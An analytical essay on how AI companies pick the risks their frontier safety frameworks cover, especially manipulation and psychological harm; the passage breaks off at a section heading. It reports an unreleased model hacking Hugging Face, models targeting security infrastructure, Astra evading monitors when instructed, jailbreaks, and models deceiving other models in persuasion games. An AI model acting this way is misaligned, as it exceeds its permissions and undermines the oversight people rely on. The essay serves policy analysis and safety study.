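# How AI Developers Decide Which Risks to Test: Manipulation and Psychological Harm in Frontier Safety Frameworks

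## What safety frameworks are and which harms are in question

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company names the severe risks it tests its most capable models for and commits to certain steps if a model turns out to be dangerous. Each company writes its own. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR.

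Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover biological weapons in some form. But only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed a model's power to manipulate people at that date, and none of the companies listed psychological harm to users, meaning damage to a person's mental health or independence from using an AI system.

### One model, start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It is a good worked example because it was the first model the company placed at the top danger level of its framework.

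The process starts with a risk category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three, which the company calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up the development of better models). Astra's problem fell under cybersecurity.

Each category has capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of the abilities that would make extra safeguards compulsory. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while still developing it.

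OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical for cybersecurity. One is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against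 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. OpenAI defines the "Critical" threshold in a paragraph of prose rather than by a score, so its staff had to judge whether all this evidence met the description.

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company had already warned in August that this might happen and had slowed the release. The safeguards had to address both criminals using the model for attacks and the model taking unauthorized actions on its own. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI put further filters behind the model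 and tightened the rules for accounts it considers risky.

Unauthorized action had already occurred during a test, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting security infrastructure within reach. Sol, with its production safeguards off, targeted the infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

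The last step is the release decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

That step takes a lot of judgment, because the standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no number. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the layers of protection. OpenAI responded that these results came from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was better behaved overall. That judgment may well be reasonable, but the same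 company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, assessed the safeguards and made the decision.

Other companies' frameworks have a similar structure. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, describes it as "if-then" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*: if a model gains a dangerous ability, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before it goes further. The details vary more. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

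### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt one on September 19 of that year. The first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of "AI safety levels", loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause the training of bigger models whenever its safety measures fell behind the level its models had reached.

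That first policy also covered only catastrophes caused directly by an AI model, which Anthropic defined as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", while acknowledging that they were important too. It left misinformation to other teams and lines of work. Manipulation is hard to classify under such a rule because it nearly always causes harm through what people go on to do. A voter who believes a fabricated story, for example, still casts the vote personally. Whether that harm is direct could be argued either way, and the answer determines whether the rule covers the risk at all.

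OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, also aimed at catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do the same. They agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which asks each company to publish a framework on "severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do when a model reaches one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

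The pledge doesn't define "severe" or list risks that every framework must cover, so a company can meet its terms without mentioning manipulation. It is also voluntary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government press release that announced it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, well after the deadline, METR counted twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks.

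### Four things that get run together

Discussions of AI and manipulation tend to mix up four harms. The harms have different causes, and a safeguard that works on one can be useless against another.

The first is honest persuasion, which usually isn't harmful. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. For example, a sixty-year-old smoker asks a chatbot whether there's any point in quitting now, the chatbot lays out the evidence accurately, and the smoker quits. People want AI systems that can do this. But clear explanation and a feel for what matters to the listener are just as useful to a liar, so a test that only measures how far a model shifts people's opinions can't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion.

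Another harm is manipulation by someone misusing a model. For example, a political operative might have a model write ten thousand posts in the voices of invented local residents, complaining about a hospital closure that nobody has planned. Companies writing frameworks usually have this kind of manipulation in mind. Where they include persuasion, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the threat as models "enabling malicious actors to conduct robust and large scale manipulation", with election interference as the example. Because a person is misusing the model, the company can train it to refuse the request, or find the person's account and close it.

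Refusing harmful requests and banning accounts don't help when a model manipulates people without being told to. For example, a shopping assistant might learn in training that completed sales earn high marks, then falsely tell a hesitant customer that a coat is the last one in stock. Neither the shop nor the customer asked for the lie, so the developer has to fix the training or catch the behavior as it happens. OpenAI made the same distinction for hacking, treating criminals using Astra and Astra acting on its own as separate dangers with separate safeguards.

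Finally, a user can come to psychological harm without anyone intending it. For example, a lonely man might talk every night for months to a chatbot that is warm and patient and tends to agree with him. He gradually stops calling his friends, and when he begins to suspect that his neighbors are spying on him, the chatbot agrees with that too. No one is running a campaign or trying to meet a sales target, and most of the chatbot's messages would seem kind if read individually.

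This last case, in which a model agrees with a deluded person, doesn't fit well with how frameworks work. A capability threshold describes something a model is able to do, on the assumption that danger grows with ability. But agreeing with a deluded person takes no great ability, so a weak model can do it, and might well do more harm than a strong one that detects that something is wrong.

These harms are hard to separate in practice. A companion chatbot may plead with a user not to log off because its operator instructed it to or because it learned to in training, and in either case the user can become more dependent on it. "Harmful manipulation" broadly means influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses and that leads to harm, but definitions vary among companies and lawmakers.

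### What being on the list changes

Astra's release shows the difference between a listed and an unlisted harm, because OpenAI tested for both.

The list includes cybersecurity and biology. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so the framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI held back parts of both development and release while it built those safeguards. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, one level below Critical. That rating also requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release.

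OpenAI also tested how Astra responds to users under 18 on subjects such as self-harm. Astra did better than earlier models, though it could still answer inappropriately. The framework doesn't define how many such answers would be too many. If the result had been worse, OpenAI might have delayed the launch anyway, but the framework would not have required it to, and outsiders could not have pointed to a published promise that the company broke by launching.

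A company may still address a harm that its framework leaves out. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it said it would address the risk through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The investigations are probably more useful than a threshold for catching a troll farm, but none of these measures ties a test result to a decision about whether to release a model.

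Some frameworks name a risk without fully covering it. OpenAI has Research Categories, such as nuclear and radiological risks, which it studies but doesn't yet treat as tracked. NVIDIA's framework names persuasion and manipulation as a risk, but it wasn't among the nine of twelve frameworks in which METR found capability thresholds. That left Google DeepMind as the only one of the twelve companies that both listed manipulation and used capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. You can therefore infer fairly little about coverage from a listed category unless you also know whether the framework gives it a threshold, a test and a consequence.

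Even when a framework fully lists a risk, its commitments depend on the company's willingness to keep them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to check that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise. Two weeks before it declared Astra Critical, it announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, saying that a document mostly dating from 2023 no longer suited the systems it was building. The law now has some influence too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework, which explains how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

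Still, the listing visibly affected Astra, which was delayed and had limits on features that paying customers would have liked to use. No such rule covers a harm that isn't listed, and companies mostly write the lists themselves. So who decides which harms to list, how do they decide, and who checks their decisions?

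## How companies choose their risk categories

Each company decides for itself which risks go on its list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published some explanation of how they choose. OpenAI checks each risk against five written criteria. Google looks for ways a model could lead to disaster, while Anthropic ranks threats by the damage it expects from them and includes only the top few. Of the three lists, only Google's includes manipulation, and Anthropic's leaves out cyber attacks, the danger that delayed OpenAI's Astra.

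### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment. Its staff look at the company's own research and, "where appropriate", ask academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If they find that a capability carries a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may make it a Tracked Category, the kind with thresholds and compulsory safeguards. The risk has to meet all five of these criteria:

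1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of model capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
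5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI defines the fourth criterion broadly, counting an outcome as new if it was not previously possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Governments have been able to make biological weapons for decades, but a model that enabled a few students to make one would still create a net new risk.

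The fifth criterion is the strangest, and OpenAI says little to defend it. In a footnote, the company credits Meta's framework with informing the criteria. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, suggests why the criterion is there. The criteria are meant to identify capabilities the company should prepare for in advance, and advance preparation matters less when developers can observe a harm and fix it as it develops. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly criticizes how OpenAI applies the fifth criterion but accepts this part of the reasoning.

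A risk that misses one or more criteria can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The five Research Categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, its ability to hide what it can do during tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people, but this risk isn't in the top tier, partly because OpenAI can't measure how much a model would help someone build one. OpenAI says that doing so takes classified knowledge and material that is very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

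These criteria may change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite concerned hacking, not the choice of categories.

### Google's paths to severe harm

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), staff start with a wide range of risks drawn from the company's internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research. They consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its setting allows it to do, then judge which risks could become severe. This process produced four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for models that accelerate AI research or undermine human control.

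For each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. In an invented example, one path is an attack on a regional power grid. A model might have to find an unknown flaw in the control software, write code to exploit it, and keep the intrusion hidden for a week. A model that can do only the first two can't complete the attack, so the threshold would be set where a model can do all three.

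The published thresholds are vaguer than that. The cyber threshold applies to a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It describes the final harm without specifying the abilities needed for the steps leading to it.

Google's procedure has fewer grounds for excluding a risk than OpenAI's. Google doesn't require a good test to exist already. It lists manipulation, with a threshold it labels exploratory, even though it calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". It also doesn't require the harm to be sudden. Google accepts that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society has some defenses against it, but it uses those facts only to argue against very expensive security for the model. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the same facts would be grounds for leaving manipulation out.

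The first step is the hardest for outsiders to check. Google names the four domains it selected but not the risks it considered and dropped. Readers can't tell from the framework whether its staff assessed emotional dependence on chatbots and judged it too mild, or never assessed it.

Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google treats these levels less strictly, in proportion to the risk. So far they exist for weapons and loss of human control, but not for cyber attacks or manipulation, though Google says it may add more. A model that could manipulate people well enough to do significant but not severe damage would therefore reach no threshold.

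### Anthropic's short list

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third covers misaligned AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and the fourth covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

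That explains why the list is short but not why it has these four items. Anthropic has to publish its criteria for choosing the items in regular Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and gives them in an appendix.

Anthropic mainly looks for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. It refers to "expected" damages, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, which it sometimes estimates roughly and sometimes reasons about informally. AI must also clearly contribute to the risk beyond what other technologies do. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there's a specific reason to think AI will change that. It also considers whether work on one threat will help with others, and whether it would get early warning, because prevention matters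 more when a threat is hard to see coming.

For example, Anthropic is worried about sabotage that raises the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by 50% or more. A model that quietly corrupts safety research doesn't kill anyone directly, but a 50% increase would carry about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself, which is enough to put sabotage near the top of the list.

You could make a similar argument for manipulation. If large-scale deception made a war 50% more likely, it would carry about half the expected harm of that war. Anthropic includes manipulation only as a step toward some other disaster, and OpenAI does something similar. For AI systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic recommends that a developer's safety argument include some combination of measures, one of which is evidence that its models don't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Long-range autonomy,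 one of OpenAI's Research Categories, includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) where an attack calls for it.

The appendix also describes Anthropic's work on the excluded harms, though the policy sets no thresholds for them. Safeguards research covers suicide, self-harm, the encouragement of user delusions, child safety and political bias. Alignment research covers sycophancy, meaning a model telling people what they want to hear, and Threat Intelligence research monitors the use of Anthropic's models in cyber attacks.

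### How bad is bad enough?

All three companies limit their frameworks to very serious harm, but only OpenAI attaches numbers to it.

| Company | Harm the framework is aimed at | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Severe harm": death, grave injury or economic damage on a large scale | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None |
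| Google | "Severe" harm, with no definition of the word | None |

Anthropic's threshold appears to be the highest. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would easily meet OpenAI's definition, but it probably wouldn't destabilize global systems. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which people will interpret differently. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave figures close to those OpenAI uses now, but Anthropic later dropped them. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) referred to "many individuals", and the 2025 version changed that to thousands of people.

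Google's glossary defines Critical Capability Levels in terms of severe harm and Tracked Capability Levels in terms of significant but not severe harm. It doesn't specify the boundary between the two, so Google can move a risk from one tier to the other without changing the framework's wording.

The kinds of harm a company counts matter as much as the threshold it sets for them. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Losing the ability to hold a fair election is a terrible harm to a country, but none of those measures capture it. Anthropic's "destabilization of global systems" might include it, depending on the country.

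These definitions are voluntary and separate from those in law. OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Three harms, five criteria

Three invented examples help illustrate the effect of OpenAI's criteria. In the first, a small group with basic lab training uses a model to engineer a contagious virus and releases it. In the second, a political operative has a model pose as thousands of local voters and chat privately with undecided people for two months, which changes the result of a close national election. In the third, a popular chatbot keeps agreeing with users who are developing delusions, and some of them come to serious harm.

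OpenAI hasn't published verdicts on cases like these. The ones below are a reading of its wording, and several could go the other way.

| Criterion | Engineered pathogen | Covert election campaign | Chatbot reinforcing delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes, up to the election result | Passes for one user, arguable for thousands |
| Measurable | Passes, using stand-ins | Arguable | Arguable |
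| Severe | Passes | Probably fails | Arguable |
| Net new | Passes | Probably passes | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes as irremediable | Arguable | Probably fails |

The pathogen meets every criterion, which isn't surprising, since biological weapons are the standard example of a frontier risk. But some of the criteria have to be read generously. OpenAI tests whether a model can help at five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting lab work. These questions are stand-ins, because no one would build a weapon to test a model. An outbreak also spreads over weeks, and vaccines and quarantine are partial remedies. The pathogen therefore meets the fifth criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, only if we judge that those remedies would come too late or do too little, which seems right for a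 bad enough virus.

The election campaign fits the severity criterion least well. Changing who wins doesn't in itself kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The campaign would meet the threshold only if it led to further harm, such as a war started by the winner, and each extra step makes the pathway less plausible. Its effect is also hard to measure. Researchers can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions, but the effect on an election also depends on how many voters the model reaches, how close the race is and whether a journalist exposes the operation. The campaign fits the novelty criterion better. Covert campaigns are old, but holding a two-month private conversation with each of 100,000 voters would once have required an enormous staff, and OpenAI's wording allows a risk to count as new on the basis of scale and cost.

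Whether a stolen election is irremediable depends on who has to remedy it. Voters can remove the winner at the next election, and a court might annul the result if the influence campaign behind it is discovered. thezvi argues that persuasion differs from other harms in this respect, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo it. That seems right for a very persuasive model, but the argument is weaker for an ordinary influence campaign, where the losing side has good reason to look for evidence of foul play.

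Whether the chatbot case meets OpenAI's criteria depends on whether the outcome is one user's death or the total across all users. One death is certainly irremediable, which satisfies the fifth criterion, but it falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe, which is the third. The total might be severe, but it meets the fifth criterion less easily because it builds up over months and the company can retrain the model after the first few cases.

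The other criteria also fit this case awkwardly. Testers can pose as a deluded user and record how often the model agrees, but this measures what the model tends to do, while OpenAI's second criterion refers to tests of capability. OpenAI probably wouldn't exclude the risk for this reason alone, since two of its Research Categories cover a model's propensities as well as its abilities. As for novelty, people encouraged each other's delusions on internet forums long before 2021, but an AI companion that answers at any hour and can discuss the subject indefinitely is new, as is the number of people who can have one.

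### A small risk to a great many people

The company can only retrain the model if it notices the first few cases, and it might not. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has a billion users and raises each user's annual risk of death by one in a million. That would cause 1,000 deaths a year, or ten per country if they were spread evenly over a hundred countries. There would be no single large incident, and each death would look like an isolated tragedy with several possible causes.

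A trial before release wouldn't find the problem either. Researchers who followed 10,000 users for a year would expect 0.01 extra deaths, so there's about a 99% chance they would see none. National statistics might not help much more. If 100 in every million of the chatbot's users would have died in similar ways anyway, that's 100,000 deaths among a billion users, and the chatbot would raise that total by 1%.

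OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from a single event. At 1,000 deaths a year, the total reaches the "thousands" in the definition by the end of the second year. The bias toward sudden disasters comes instead from the fifth criterion and from the habit of imagining each risk as something a particular person does on a particular day. A company could keep its severity figures and cover this kind of harm just by stating that it adds up deaths across users and over time.

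Anthropic's method is better suited to such cases, at least in theory, because expected damages don't depend on whether harm is spread out. If a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as for the chatbot. If the chance is 1 in 100, the toll is 100,000. (These figures are invented too.) Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten, or probably a hundred, so the ranking depends heavily on judgment. There are still decent reasons to worry more about the pandemic, since it could be far worse than estimated and there may be no chance to learn from the first one.

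A chatbot could also prevent more deaths than it causes. If it talks two people in every million out of suicide each year, it saves 2,000 lives and causes 1,000 deaths. A framework that counted only the deaths it caused would be misleading, and one that counted neither the deaths nor the lives saved would miss that the company could fix the harm and keep the benefit.

### Gaps from measurement and from the search for a culprit

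A threshold is of little use if you can't tell when a model has reached it, so it makes sense to require a good test. But this requirement creates a different sort of gap, because how well companies can measure a risk depends partly on how hard they have tried. A company builds its best tests for the risks on its list, so an unlisted risk can stay unmeasured for years and then fail the criterion because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI's Research Categories are a sensible answer, since the company commits to working on better tests, but they only help with risks that OpenAI already thinks could contribute to severe harm.

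Frameworks cover risks that no one has thought of even less well. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a separate category for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. OpenAI now reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. thezvi objects that this amounts to waiting until an unknown risk becomes known, and that it's hopeless to defend only against moves you can describe in detail. The objection has some force, though it's unclear what a company would do differently in practice if its list included "unknown unknowns". It can't write a test for a risk it hasn't identified, so the most it can do is leave a wider margin of safety and look harder for surprises.

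The last kind of gap comes from sorting risks by who is to blame. Google places manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. The election campaign fits that definition, but the chatbot that reinforces delusions doesn't, since neither the user nor the company is attacking anyone. The chatbot doesn't fit Google's misalignment domain either, because that domain covers models that reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, and a chatbot can harm a lonely person without threatening human control of AI.

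The same goes for a business that tells its companion chatbot to plead with users not to log off. The business is a paying customer of the AI developer and wants to sell more subscriptions, so few people would call it a threat actor.

OpenAI's division between malicious users and misaligned models leaves a similar gap. OpenAI calls these two of the main ways a risk can arise, so it doesn't claim the list is complete. thezvi notes that Google's broader safety writing also covers mistakes and dangers that arise between several AI systems, and that OpenAI's framework lacks both categories. The chatbot's behavior may be best described as a mistake, because it followed the user's lead, as it usually should, in a conversation where that was wrong.

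### Is a short list the right choice?

The companies argue that they protect people better by concentrating on a few risks. Anthropic says that focusing on a small number of risks is a better way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that these safeguards often partly carry over to other risks. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google presents its framework as a complement to its other safety work, which covers the other risks.

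There is decent evidence that this work is hard to do well across many risk categories. Anthropic used to reassess its models every three months, but found that the schedule pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of running more thorough ones and improving their methods. It moved to six months in 2024. It also had to revise its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic had this trouble with a single threshold, despite having many staff who focus on such problems. Safeguards also require more computing. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. A company with twenty categories might well test all of them poorly.

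The claim that safeguards built for one risk also protect against others is more doubtful for manipulation and psychological harm. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on which users get exemptions, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. Much of this would also help against hackers, but it would do very little for someone whose chatbot affirms a paranoid belief, such as that the neighbors are spying on them.

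The companies already do much of the work on the harms they leave out, including tests like the ones OpenAI ran on Astra and self-harm. Adding such a harm to the framework would take some extra effort, mostly in deciding what result would be unacceptable. The bigger burden is that the company would then have to act on the result, perhaps by holding back a model that is ready to sell. That could be a good reason to leave a harm out if the tests are so crude that they would block useful models needlessly. But the companies don't give this reason, which is different from being short of staff.

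Google's lower tier suggests that companies have an option between applying full requirements to a risk and leaving it off the list. They can track a less severe risk, apply lighter requirements and still commit to a decision. If that works for a chemical attack that would be significant but not severe, it could probably also work for manipulation or for a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users.

The companies disagree about cyber attacks, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these lists follow from the criteria. OpenAI considers cyber attacks dangerous enough to slow down its most important release of the year, and Google has a threshold for them. Anthropic, with access to much the same evidence, leaves them to its threat intelligence team. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in how each company sees the danger, but it also means that criteria like these leave a company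 plenty of room to reach the list it prefers.

Outsiders could judge that better if companies published the risks they rejected, with reasons. OpenAI has come closest. When it changed its categories in 2025, it explained in one paragraph why it had moved nuclear risks and in another why it had dropped persuasion. In the four-sentence paragraph on persuasion, OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

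## How OpenAI added, removed and partly restored manipulation

OpenAI made persuasion one of its four tracked risks in December 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and restored a version of it in its compliance framework in May 2026. It also published risk levels, test results and some of its reasons, so this is the fullest public record of a company changing which risks it tracks.

### Four levels of persuasion

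In 2023, OpenAI's leadership expected AI to become very persuasive quite soon. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quoted chief executive Sam Altman as expecting "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The trial version of the Preparedness Framework, released that December, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

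OpenAI was mostly worried that models would make strong persuasion cheap. Such persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, like a campaigner's long talk with a single voter or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce the most persuasive content it was capable of for almost no money. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the highest level of human persuasion it could mass-produce, whether in articles or in conversation.

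| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level | What the rating allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content with "comparable persuasive effectiveness to reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are very common and have little impact | Release |
| Medium | Content as effective as "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a chat with a random person | Similar to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" | Release |
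| High | Content with an effect "empirically comparable" to that of "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Content that can get "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling countries, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither |

OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards, and the rating with safeguards determined what the company could do with it. The persuasion category covered more than political propaganda. It included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering, and the notes on the Medium rating mention scams and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one target).

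These levels don't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, and the gap between Medium and High is enormous. OpenAI never explained what a "country-wide change agent" is. Presumably it means someone like the leader of a national movement, but such a person's influence comes from a reputation built over years, a large following and many allies. It's hard to think of an experiment that would show a chatbot to be "empirically comparable". OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative and would need refining.

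A model rated Medium can still do harm. To use invented numbers, a canvasser who earns $20 an hour and talks to four people an hour costs $5 per conversation. At that rate, 100,000 conversations cost $500,000. A Medium model could hold them about as well for perhaps $1,000. OpenAI accepted that risk from the start in its release rule.

### Three models rated Medium

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI published persuasion ratings of Medium for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, though it based them on quite different tests.

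For GPT-4o, OpenAI measured how far the model's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, and compared their effect with that of articles by professional writers. According to DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text*, the AI versions were no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI had set its risk cut-offs before running the tests, which is good practice because it makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Under those cut-offs, voice was rated Low and text just inside Medium.

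That seems about right. If the model had been as good as the professionals, you'd expect it to win about six of the twelve comparisons, so it was probably a little worse, which fits the description "typical human-written content".

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion, a category OpenAI later removed, and Low for every other category. A model's overall rating was the highest of its category ratings, so GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, was rated Medium overall because of persuasion alone.

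For o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The model wrote replies to real posts, and human raters scored them alongside replies from forum users. OpenAI reported that o1 and GPT-4o would beat a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. This result is more impressive than the opinion study's, but it is weaker evidence. The raters judged how persuasive the replies seemed to them, but they weren't the people the replies were meant to persuade. The human replies also came from whichever forum users had chosen to answer.

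The Reddit result also shows that a model could become much more persuasive without its rating changing. A model that matched the average forum user would be rated Medium, and so would one that was more persuasive than nine in ten users, because neither is anywhere near leading a national movement.

By the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI was also testing its models on each other. In one game, a model plays a con artist who tries to persuade GPT-4o to hand over some of its $100. In a second game, the model tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner realizing what is going on. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reported that GPT-4.5 won the codeword game 72% of the time, more often than any other model in OpenAI's test.

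In the money game, GPT-4.5 had an interesting tactic. It told its target that "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would be a great help", according to All Global News' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, and it received smaller donations than other OpenAI models did. So whether it was the best con artist depends on what you count. A model that gets $3 from 60 targets in 100 has the higher success rate, but it makes $180, while one that gets $30 from only 20 targets makes $600. (These figures are invented.)

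The codeword game comes closer to manipulation than the Reddit comparison does, because the model can only win by hiding its aim. But the target in both games is another AI, trained to be helpful and playing with imaginary money. It's unclear how well a win over GPT-4o predicts success against a suspicious person with real money. OpenAI also defined its four levels by effects on people, and no score in either game translates into one of them, so its staff had to use their judgment.

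OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates persuasion risk Medium, the same as weapons, and rates cybersecurity and autonomy Low. OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with its existing models. According to another copy of the article about the money game, on the site Kowatek, OpenAI was revising how it tested for real-world persuasion risks, such as spreading misleading information at scale. Seven weeks later, it removed the persuasion category.

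### Why OpenAI removed it

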